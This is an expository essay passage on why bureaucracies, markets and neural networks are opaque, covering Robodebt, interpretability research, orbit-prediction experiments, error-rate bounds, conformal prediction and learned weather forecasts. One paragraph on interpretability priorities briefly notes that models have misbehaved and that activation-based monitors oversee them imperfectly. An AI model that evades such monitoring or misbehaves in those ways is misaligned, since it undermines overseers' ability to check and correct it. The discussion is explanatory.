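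The people who received the debts usually didn't know the rule, because the notices gave no explanation. The same calculation was therefore comprehensible to the officials who designed it and opaque to Mia. Danzig argues that people who complain that they can't understand a bureaucracy are mostly upset that the bureaucracy doesn't understand them. That fits Robodebt only in part. The system did ignore the one fact that mattered, which was when Mia worked. But if the notice had told her that the department divided her yearly income by 26, she would have known what to dispute and which payslips to look for. (She might not have had them. The department went back about five years, and its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months.)

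### Schliesser's argument

Both scandals led to large investigations, which produced more files, more rules and more officials to check other officials. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, thinks this is how government normally develops. He applies Humphreys's idea of opacity to whoever is responsible for a decision and has limited time to make it. A ruler can't be everywhere, so the ruler sets up a bureaucracy to report on what is happening. But the ruler can't follow everything inside the bureaucracy either, and needs specialists, auditors and courts to check it. These are opaque too, and need managing in turn. Costs and diminishing returns limit this growth, but Schliesser expects language models to speed it up.

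He claims that bureaucracies both manage opacity and create it. Tom's office is a small example. The manager uses its reports to learn how many of the hundreds of claimants have casual earnings. She would know almost nothing about the claimants without these reports, but relying on them means depending on a chain of forms and summaries that she can't check in the time she has.

How opaque a process is depends a lot on how people divide the work. Schliesser's earlier essay, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, discusses the human computers who calculated mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each worker needed to understand only one step, but a leading mathematician had designed the whole procedure and could in principle check any part of it. The essay contrasts this with Adam Smith's remark that the number of people who help supply even a poor labourer's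 belongings "exceeds all computation". Nobody designed that process as a whole, so nobody can survey it. Robodebt's calculations resembled the work on the tables, while the intelligence on Iraq came closer to Smith's example, since several agencies and a foreign service each held a part.

Schliesser worries that language models make an old problem of government worse, because they replace steps that people could follow and make failures harder to learn from. After a plane crash, investigators use flight recorders and wreckage to work backward to the cause. When a language model contributes to a disaster, they may be able to show that its output caused the damage without being sure why the model produced it.

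### Can an auditor find out afterwards?

D. S. Battistoli, a reader, replied to Schliesser that a ruler can send an auditor to ask officials why they did something. The officials may lie or forget, but in principle the auditor can still find out. Battistoli argued that, as far as anyone knows, no auditor could do the same for a language model, however much time they had. Schliesser welcomed the reply but didn't want to rule out that future tools will make models easier to audit.

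Investigators eventually worked out how one informant came to support an entire assessment, and a presidential commission used emails, drafts and interviews to trace what happened to the doubts. But this happened only after a war, and it required access to secret files. The commission also did not interview Curveball or the German officials, who told the Los Angeles Times that his information was mostly secondhand and impossible to confirm.

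Robodebt shows that an audit can leave people worse informed than no audit would, if the auditor accepts a false explanation from officials who still have something to hide. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal. Senior officials gave him an untrue account of why the lawyers' earlier objections no longer applied. His report concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

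The royal commission succeeded where he had failed, with legal powers, 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents. Even so, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the commission had so little direct evidence of what had happened that it had to rely heavily on emails, briefs and other papers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) then heard from more than 40 witnesses in a separate investigation of six people the royal commission had referred to it. Officials' memories would not have been enough, so Battistoli's auditor depends on the files Weber described. This is presumably why *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends setting standards for documenting important decisions and publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated ones.

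Battistoli also underestimates what people can find out about a model. His main example is a hiring program at Amazon, which was not a language model. It learned from past hiring to mark down CVs that contained words associated with women. By his own account, Amazon had a good idea what in the data caused this but couldn't get rid of it. The example shows how hard a model can be to correct, but not that nobody could trace the problem.

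Another reader, SusanC, pointed out that some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. SusanC had used this text to work out why a model approved stories with an implied romance when asked to screen for explicit sex. The model had written that the stories contained nothing explicit, which meant the fault lay in the instructions. Such reasoning isn't guaranteed to be understandable, as SusanC noted, and an official's testimony has similar limits.

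I think a bureaucracy is more comprehensible than a language model in one respect and less so in another. An office passes its work along in words, so an auditor can often read why officials reached a conclusion and judge whether the reason was any good. Most of the steps inside a language model are arithmetic that people cannot yet fully translate into reasons. But an engineer with a saved copy of a model can change one sentence of its input and rerun it as often as necessary, while nobody can repeat the CIA's December meeting with a blunter note to see whether Powell would have given a different speech.

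This advantage disappears if nobody saved the model. A third reader of Schliesser's essay, who works in operations research, noted that companies can change a language model product without warning, and its results may change significantly. A welfare office that rents such a product to summarize its claims may be unable to run the same version a year later. It will also have no supervisor to question about the 9%. An auditor could still compare the summary with Tom's file and the other 412, but only if the office kept the clerk's notes as well as the forms.

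## Whether correlation is what makes a system opaque

Mia could not follow the calculation behind her debt, although it was only a division by 26, because the notice did not include it. The regional manager could not find out that Tom was still unpaid, because the form had no box for it. Readers of the 2002 assessment of Iraq could not see how much of it depended on one man, because the information was split among several agencies. Correlation did not cause any of these problems, although Danzig attributes the opacity of systems like these to it.

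Their cases point to three other causes. Someone may keep a system's workings secret, the system may discard information that a person would need, or it may have too many parts for anyone to follow. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* also lists technical illiteracy, which is a fact about the reader. A stock exchange or a language model has several of these causes at once, so it is easier to find out which one matters by looking at smaller systems.

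### Readable correlations and unreadable causes

The greenhouse regression was a correlation that anyone could read, and so is a simple spam filter. A filter of the type called Naive Bayes counts how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. Suppose "prize" is eight times as common in spam, "free" is twice as common in spam, and "meeting" is four times as common in ordinary mail. If half of all mail is spam, the odds that a message with all three words is spam are

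1 × 8 × 2 × 1/4 = 4

to 1, or 80%. Without "prize" they fall to 1 to 2, or 33%. The filter contains no theory of why swindlers write about prizes, yet its owner can see why it blocked the message and which word to change.

Climate simulations, by contrast, can be opaque even though scientists build them largely from physical laws about how air moves and heat spreads. In Beisbart's sea-level example, it was extremely hard to say what a different treatment of clouds would do. One reason is that small differences can grow quickly, as they do in weather simulations. If a difference of a thousandth of a degree in the starting temperature doubles every day, it becomes about one degree after ten days. A meteorologist may know every law in the program and still have to run it twice to see what that difference does.

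Physicists have had similar trouble with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random draws. For example, a physicist can estimate how many neutrons will get through a wall by simulating a million of them and drawing random numbers for every collision. The laws for a single collision are familiar, but nobody reads through millions of collisions. Some Monte Carlo simulations were inscrutable in practice, and physicists used them anyway. According to Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, Humphreys saw about thirty years ago that this experience might apply to neural networks.

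So correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for opacity. Danzig's weaker claim, that correlation *predisposes* a system to opacity, could still be true if correlation tends to introduce one of the other causes of opacity.

### Too many parts

The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard devised a way to test possible causes one at a time. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, starts with a model that people can easily follow, such as a small decision tree or Naive Bayes classifier. He then asks whether it would become opaque if it acquired one property of a neural network. He considers five:

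- *Nonlinearity.* An income tax that starts above a threshold is nonlinear, and people can follow it.
- *Continuous values.* A rule about people over a certain height and age uses continuous values and is easy to understand.
- *Hidden variables.* A network combines its inputs into quantities that nobody defined in advance. But people combine variables all the time, for instance when they multiply volume by density to get mass.
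- *Training in small batches.* This causes learning opacity if the order of the examples affects the result, but experts may still be able to follow the finished model.
- *Size.* Nobody can keep a decision tree with a million branches in mind, so size is enough to hide why an output follows from an input.

Søgaard found no example in the literature of a small model whose outputs experts could not explain, and he suggests there may be none. He did not test whether correlation makes a model opaque, and did not need to, because the models he starts with are purely correlational and he counts them as transparent.

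Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. A national election has millions of inputs, and every voter can understand the result. *Stop comparing spells* makes a similar point about genome-wide association studies, which check a great many genetic variants for links to a disease. The statistics are complex, but the study breaks down into steps people can understand. Someone who understands the test for one variant has a good idea of what happens with the others.

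Correlation matters less to a system's opacity than whether the effect of one part depends on the rest. If a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs and each adds a fixed amount to the score, 20 numbers and a starting value describe it completely. If every combination can have its own effect, a full description needs 2²⁰ (1,048,576) numbers. Neural networks don't reach that extreme, but their parts interact enough that explaining them one by one doesn't explain the whole.

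Programs that people write without machine learning can also have too many parts for one person to understand. *From PhysioNet to foundation models* doubts that any one person can explain how a commercial cardiology algorithm works, because so many people have modified these programs over so many years. Its author can fully explain only the code he wrote alone as a doctoral student, which included a neural network.

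### Missing information

With enough time, a person may be able to work through a system with too many parts. But time doesn't help if the necessary information is gone, as it is for a baker who knows only the price of wheat.

Training can lose information in the same way. Søgaard points out that we may be unable to tell how even a network with only two weights came to have them, because engineers often don't record the random order of the training examples. A log of the training run would supply the missing facts without making the network any less correlational.

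Danzig calls this loss "reduction", but he blames it mainly for resentment. In markets and bureaucracies, reduction seems to account for much more of the opacity than correlation does. The manager would have understood Tom's situation at once from the clerk's conversation with him, but no causal theory could have recovered it from the figure of 9%.

### Secrecy, and Kroll's argument

Criminal justice professionals use a tool called FOTRES to assess the risk an offender poses. A private company owns it, and only the developers have unrestricted access to its workings. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* notes that the algorithm may not be particularly complex. If so, only secrecy prevents offenders, researchers and the professionals who use it from understanding it. One published defence of the secrecy is that it prevents users from manipulating the results, but users can still manipulate them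 by trying different inputs and watching the outputs.

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that opacity generally comes from decisions like this one. He says no designed system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody built it for a purpose and somebody decided it was good enough to use. Those people must have had reasons, which others can ask for. If the reasons were not good, Kroll calls the result malpractice and does not accept the machine's complexity as an excuse.

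He describes two ways to understand a system without following its calculations. One is to examine the design: what the system is for, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how they tested it. Suppose a lender's model has found that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans more often. A reviewer can reject that model without tracing its calculations, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. The other way is to compare inputs, outputs and outcomes. The news organization ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a program that rates how likely people are to be arrested again, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

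Robodebt fits Kroll's argument well, because officials chose the averaging rule and could have explained it. Large neural networks fit it less well. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the conditions for growth, but no design document describes the resulting mechanisms. Kroll accepts that learned systems are hard to understand mechanically, but he considers deploying one without further investigation a choice. Markets fit his argument even less well, because people design the rules of an exchange, but nobody designed the price of wheat or certified that it was fit for use.

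Understanding a system is also different from understanding a result. The haymaking farmer knows what a barometer is for and how well its past readings matched the weather, so he understands it in both of Kroll's ways. But he still can't say why the needle fell this morning. Most of what Kroll asks for would help people decide whether a result is credible. Kroll would probably accept this, since he thinks that explanations of single decisions are often unnecessary and can make a wrong answer look plausible.

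### Are all intelligent decisions opaque?

Danzig remarks that humans are often opaque to each other and even to themselves. Thomson, van Stein and colleagues develop this point in *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI*. People make up reasons for their decisions after the fact. When researchers ask people to think aloud, people hide their motives or can't put everything into words in time, and brain recordings give only a fragmented picture. After reviewing several theories of human thought, Thomson and colleagues doubt that any of these theories will soon explain a particular person's decisions. They conclude that intelligent decision-making may be intrinsically opaque.

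Søgaard gives the example of a doctor, Mary, who has treated many patients for sleep apnea, all of whom happened to have bushy eyebrows. Her new patient, Eric, sleeps badly and has bushy eyebrows too. She diagnoses sleep apnea, and Eric suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Mary can't tell from memory whether he is right, because she may be unaware of the bias and may have forgotten her old patients' faces. If a neural network had made the diagnosis, an engineer could print out every calculation it made about Eric. Søgaard therefore thinks that networks are in practice less opaque than people.

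If human decisions are also opaque, that counts against Danzig's explanation. He credits humans with insight into causes, so a lack of that insight can't explain why their decisions are opaque.

The argument that the opacity is intrinsic is weaker. Thomson and colleagues show that psychologists have not yet explained human decisions, then suggest that they may never do so because the brain may be chaotic, like the weather. But a result that chaos makes hard to predict can still be understood afterwards. Nobody can predict how a tossed coin will land, yet a high-speed film of the toss would show why it came up heads.

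### Kepler, Newton and a neural network

Danzig uses an example from astronomy to explain the difference between correlation and causal insight. Johannes Kepler spent four years trying to find a shape that fit the planets' orbits, and found that they were ellipses without knowing why. About two-thirds of a century later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet toward the sun. Two groups of researchers have since tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits ends up with something like Newton's theory.

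Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

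Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends on the *state* of its solar system, meaning the masses and the relative positions and velocities. To test whether the network relied on this state, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on each of 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the state, then looked at how it generalized. A network that relied on the state should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

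They also trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law is

force ∝ m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues then used a program that searches for a formula to match the network's answers. On one sample of solar systems it came up with

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

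which doesn't contain the distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all nonsensical. The test itself was capable of finding the right law, because it did so every time for a comparison model that received the true state.

Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such networks learn instead in the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones. But when the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in a way that left the same moves legal. It had apparently kept only as much information about the board as it needed to predict moves. This is a kind of coarse-graining, and it worked well for the original task but not for reconstructing the board.

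### Changing what the network can see

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues had represented space. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training it had only a rough map, in which a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Without a good measure of distance, a network can hardly work out a force that depends on it.

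Liu and colleagues used plain numbers for the coordinates instead. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding a little random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong positions. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

Newton's theory needs only two. Suppose a planet moves along a line and goes from 10 to 12 in one time step. With no force it would continue to 14. If it gets only to 13, something has pulled it back by 1. For short time steps, the general rule is roughly

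next position = 2 · current position − previous position + effect of the force

Liu and colleagues used *linear probes* to look for forces inside the network. A linear probe tests whether some weighted sum of the numbers inside a network matches a given quantity, such as the force on the planet. They also probed for the dimensions and direction of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | Match with forces (R²) | Match with the ellipse (R²) | Predictions of the orbit |
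|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The network given 100 past positions seems to have done what Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to them and continuing the curve. Two positions were too little information to fit an ellipse well, and the network given only those encoded forces. Kepler's method predicted better because noise in a few positions matters less when there are 100 of them. So someone choosing between the networks by accuracy would have picked the one whose method was further from Newton's.

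Liu and colleagues call both networks world models. Only the one with two positions comes close to representing the laws of motion, and even that one captures less than Newton's theory does, because the sun had the same mass in every simulated orbit and the network could not learn how the force depends on mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the masses, which made their task harder.

### What probes can and cannot show

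A successful probe shows that a quantity can be read from a network's internal numbers, but not that the network uses it. The rule for the next position illustrates the problem. If the previous, current and next positions in the example are 10, 12 and 13, then

13 − 2 · 12 + 10 = −1

which is the pull of the sun. A network that held these three positions would therefore contain the pull, up to a small error, even if it had found the next position in some other way. This works for the horizontal and vertical parts of the force. The overall strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so finding that as well is better evidence.

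Vafa and colleagues add that researchers may be able to read several different descriptions of the state from the same network, and a probe can't show which one the network uses. A stronger test would change the encoded force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match. Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. Liu and colleagues could look for forces because Newton had already discovered them, and they acknowledge that their network does not give his equations.

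The network that encoded forces was therefore no easier to interpret than the one that encoded ellipses. Researchers had to search both with the same tool, and they needed to know the answer in advance. A world model may help a network handle unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't make the network comprehensible.

### Do only humans grasp causes?

Danzig wrote in January 2022 that only humans had insight into causes, citing experts who described deep learning as fitting a function to data. That description is still correct, but it doesn't rule out insight, since Newton's law of gravitation is also a function that fits data.

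Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, accepts that neural networks are elaborate curve fitters but argues that they can still understand things. On his account, a system understands a property of the world if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, is stably connected to what it models, and supports reliable predictions. He thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of many pieces that work locally, with few general principles to unite them. The five force laws that Vafa and colleagues found would be an extreme example.

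Freeborn deliberately sets a low standard, and he does not claim that meeting it amounts to knowing a causal mechanism. But Danzig's statement is out of date even by a stricter standard. Language models now routinely find what is causing an error in a program, change the code, and test whether the change worked. We would say that a person who did this understood the cause. The orbit experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee such understanding, so researchers have to check for it in each system and each subject.

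### Taking networks apart

Researchers who reverse-engineer networks have shown that training on examples can produce something that people fully understand. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a small transformer that had learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that it represented each number as angles on several circles and added numbers by adding the angles. For inputs a and b, it gave each possible answer c a score that was close to a sum of terms of the form

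cos(w · (a + b − c))

with a different value of w for each circle. A cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score. On a circle that turns once every 113 hours, the answer next to the correct one would score 0.998 instead of 1, which is too close for comfort. Adding several circles that turn at different speeds makes the difference much larger. When the researchers removed the parts of the calculation that used these circles, the network failed, and when they removed the rest, it still worked.

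Nobody had programmed this method into the network. The network was opaque to everyone until Nanda and colleagues worked the method out, and its weights had not changed in the meantime. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that learning from patterns makes a system permanently opaque. It also qualifies Søgaard's suggestion about small models, because experts needed a long investigation to explain this one, even though the mathematics of its task was already familiar.

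Language models are much larger, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's researchers got around this by splitting the activity of the neurons in a tiny language model into thousands of "features", most of which people could interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), they found millions of features in a much larger model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned that feature up, the model claimed to be the bridge. These results cast doubt on the claim in *Stop comparing spells* that a deep network has no clean intermediate representations. But a list of every feature would only help an investigator know where to look. It wouldn't explain why the model produced a particular output.

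No one has a complete account of how a large model works, and the groups that were trying to produce one have changed their priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a case in which pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless, but subtracting a model's internal activity on one prompt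 from its activity on another worked.

These changes don't show that a complete account is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency, because models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. But skilled, well-funded teams spent years on the problem without solving it, so for now large models remain opaque even to the people with the best access and tools.

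### Models that are readable from the start

Cynthia Rudin thinks people should often avoid the problem by not using opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argued that a simplified explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always agreed with the model, people could use the explanation instead.

Her best-known example is a rival to COMPAS that fits in one sentence. It predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm found these rules in the data, and they were about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules are pure correlation, and a defendant can check them in a minute. (This doesn't make them fair. A young man with no record might reasonably object to a prediction based on his age and sex.)

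The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Thomson and colleagues treat this trade-off as well known, and Breiman's forests made about half as many errors as single trees on his breast cancer data. Rudin replies that for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and previous offences, the difference is often small or disappears once researchers prepare the data well. The Rashomon effect gives her some support, because if very many models fit about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

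Her argument is much weaker for photographs and language, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing. Nobody has a one-page set of rules that translates a menu as well as a neural network does. Engineers can shrink a network, sometimes by removing 19 out of every 20 weights with only a small loss of performance. But as Søgaard points out, a network that started with a million weights would still have 50,000. He compares this to summarizing a novel, where a shorter summary is easier to take in but leaves out more of the story. So readable models are a real alternative for many loan and bail decisions, but not yet for translation.

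### What remains of "intrinsic"

The best defence of Danzig's claim is that one theory can replace many patterns. Newton's one formula covers every planet, whereas the network that Vafa and colleagues trained behaved as if it had a different formula for each sample. A system without a theory may therefore need more parts to do the same job, which would predispose it to opacity, as Danzig says. But the tendency has exceptions in both directions. Kepler's ellipse is a correlation, yet it is simple enough to draw with two pins and a loop of string. Climate scientists have excellent theories and still write programs that nobody can follow in full.

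Opacity follows more directly from reduction than from correlation. A wheat price that came with every trader's reasons would take months to read and would no longer save the baker any trouble. People who see only a summary don't see what it leaves out. Others may still have those details, because an office can keep its files and an engineer can log a training run. The loss is hardest to avoid in markets, where many traders never tell anyone their reasons.

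Opacity is also hard to avoid for someone who has little time and relies on a system because it considers more than any one person could. This is close to Schliesser's version of the idea, and it is the strongest sense of "intrinsic" that the evidence supports. This kind of opacity has little to do with correlation. If a hospital replaced a neural network with an equally large simulation of the heart, built entirely from the laws of physics and chemistry, a doctor with ten minutes for each patient would find it no easier to follow.

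## How testing supports belief in a system nobody understands

The doctor with ten minutes could not follow either program, but the hospital could count how often each one is wrong. Suppose it runs the neural network on 10,000 past patients whose illnesses doctors have since confirmed, and the network misdiagnoses 100 of them, an error rate of 1%. The hospital cares more about the *true* error rate, the rate among all the patients it might treat. A statistician can set an upper limit on this rate without looking inside the network.

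### How much 10,000 cases can show

One way to get the ceiling is Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If n independent test cases come from the same population as future cases, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, we set this to 0.05 and solve for t. With 10,000 cases, t is about 0.012, so the true error rate is below about 2.2%. The 95% describes the method, which over many uses will set the ceiling too low at most one time in 20.

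The formula includes nothing about the network, so the same ceiling would apply to a clerk or a panel of professors who had made 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases.

Hoeffding's ceiling is conservative because it also covers tests with partial credit. When every answer is either right or wrong, the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of each number of errors. If the true error rate were 1.2%, the test would produce about 120 errors on average, and 100 or fewer less than 5% of the time. Using the binomial distribution therefore lowers the ceiling from 2.2% to about 1.2%.

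Suppose a system makes no errors in 3,000 cases. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of getting all 3,000 right would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the upper limit on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 0.1%. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this limit.

| Errors | Cases | Hoeffding ceiling | Binomial ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
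| 100 | 10,000 | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.0001% |

Rare disasters are hard to rule out by testing. As the last row shows, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million cases without an error. A hospital that tested 100 patients a day would need 82 years to reach that number, and a single error would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million cases.

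These calculations are easy to misuse. Ten scans from each of 1,000 patients are not 10,000 independent cases, because if a patient has an unusual heart, the network will probably get all ten scans wrong. A company might also try 1,000 networks on the same patients and report only the best result, which may be due to luck. We can allow for this by dividing the 5% by 1,000 before solving Hoeffding's inequality for t. The ceiling for a network with 100 errors then rises surprisingly little, from 2.2% to 3.2%, but the hospital can make this correction only if the company discloses how many networks it tried.

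A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group. If 200 of the 10,000 patients were children and the network misdiagnosed 60 of them, its error rate for children would be 30%, but its overall error rate could still be 1%.

### Conformal prediction

A ceiling on the error rate does not show how far off a particular prediction might be. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, puts a range around each prediction. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as a way to build on an existing model, so the model can be entirely opaque.

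Suppose a network predicts each day's highest temperature, and we want ranges that contain the actual temperature at least 80% of the time.

1. We take nine past days that the network did not train on and measure how far off it was on each. From smallest to largest, the errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3 and 4.0 degrees.
2. The network predicts 21 degrees for tomorrow. For each temperature y that might occur, we work out how large the network's error would then be.
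3. We calculate a score for y, using the formula in *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025):

p(y) = (number of past errors at least as large as the error for y, plus 1) / (number of past days, plus 1)

4. We keep every temperature whose score is above 0.2, the share of misses we are willing to accept.

If tomorrow reached 23 degrees, the error would be 2. Two past errors were at least that large, so the score is 3/10 and we keep 23. At 24 degrees the error would be 3. Only one past error was at least that large, so the score is 2/10 and we drop 24. We keep temperatures from 18.7 to 23.3 degrees, which is 2.3 degrees either side of the prediction.

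The guarantee comes from ranking the errors by size. Tomorrow's error brings the total to ten. Suppose the days are *exchangeable*, which *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in every order. Then tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the range contains the temperature. We didn't need to assume that errors follow a bell curve or that the network predicts well.

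A bad network's ranges are still right 80% of the time, but they are wide. If its second-largest error had been 15 degrees, the range would run from 6 to 36. Nine days are too few for a useful 95% guarantee. Even a temperature of 500 degrees gets a score of 1/10, which is above 0.05, so the range would have to include every temperature. It takes at least 19 days before a 95% range can exclude any.

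The guarantee is also an average over days. If three days in four are calm and the range is right on 90% of those, it could be right on only half of the stormy days and still reach 80% overall. Mondrian conformal prediction addresses this by making the calculation separately for each group, such as calm days and stormy days. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers this method and other ways to get guarantees for particular kinds of cases. The method requires enough past cases in every group, and somebody has to think of the groups in advance.

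Hoeffding's inequality, the binomial ceiling and conformal prediction all depend on future cases resembling the tested ones. If the nine days came from a quiet spring and tomorrow falls in a stormy autumn, tomorrow's error could easily be larger than all nine. The calculations can't reveal this risk because they use only the past errors.

### What goes into a learned weather forecast

Weather forecasting is a good example of how much testing can support belief in a system, because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day. It also allows a direct comparison between correlation and theory. Physics-based models use physical laws, as climate simulations do, while learned models are neural networks trained on past weather.

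The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both physics-based and learned models. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that a forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A program combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast to produce an *analysis*, a complete picture of the atmosphere. The physics-based model works forward from this analysis. A typical learned model starts from the same kind of analysis, predicts the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step.

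ECMWF's learned model is called AIFS. According to ECMWF, engineers trained the second version of its ensemble system first on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, and then on the centre's own analyses from 2018 to 2024. ERA5 uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. The learned models therefore depend a good deal on physics, even though nobody programmed the laws of motion into them. ECMWF is also trying out a model that works directly from observations, without an analysis.

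### Keeping score

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the centre continually monitors the accuracy of its forecasts and publishes the results. Outsiders also score forecasts. The company Brightband, for example, runs *Operational WeatherBench*, a public ranking of learned and physics-based models that it updates with daily scores.

To score a single predicted temperature, forecasters measure its error. But they usually run an *ensemble* of perhaps 50 forecasts that differ, for instance, because each starts from a slightly different estimate of the atmosphere's state. If 15 of the 50 exceed 35 degrees, the ensemble gives a 30% chance of such heat. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the temperature exceeds 35 degrees and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30%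 scores 0.49 on a day that hot and 0.09 on any other.

A forecaster gets the best average Brier score, where lower is better, by giving an honest probability. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% averages 0.21, 50% averages 0.25, and 0% averages 0.30. The *continuous ranked probability score*, the usual measure for ensembles, in effect adds up Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold.

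Learned models now do better than physics-based ones on these measures. ECMWF put AIFS into regular service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based model. For rain, the gain is between half a day and a day, so a learned forecast for four days ahead is about as good as a physics-based one for three to three and a half days ahead.

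Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, shows that the physics-based model took about 30 years to reduce its error in five-day temperature forecasts by 25%. The learned model reduces the error by another 10–15%, a gain that would normally take years. In winter, it also usually makes 10–20% fewer large errors. It does worse in mountainous areas, and its grid points are about 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model.

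The scores for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Learned models are very good at predicting where a storm will go:

- In Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, figures from a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center put Google DeepMind's model ahead of all other public guidance on storm tracks in 2026, and ahead of the Center's own forecasts.
- Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared a Google model called FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. FGN gave better forecasts of the storm's position for about 90% of them.

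But learned models tend to underestimate how strong storms will get. Haiden and Chevallier found this for AIFS, and Chalumeau and colleagues found it for FGN. A University at Albany team that tested a Google cyclone model on 385 storms found it too, according to the Taiwanese news report *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (商傳媒, 2026). That model beat the US government's hurricane models overall and raised fewer false alarms about storms that strengthen rapidly. But its range of predicted outcomes was too narrow, and it did better in some oceans than in others.

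Storm tracks are easier to predict partly because large-scale winds steer the storms, and those winds are not unusual. Extremely strong storms are rare, so the training data contain few examples. Keeping separate scores for track and peak wind is enough to let a forecaster rely on a learned model for the track and be more sceptical about the peak wind.

### Weather more extreme than the training data

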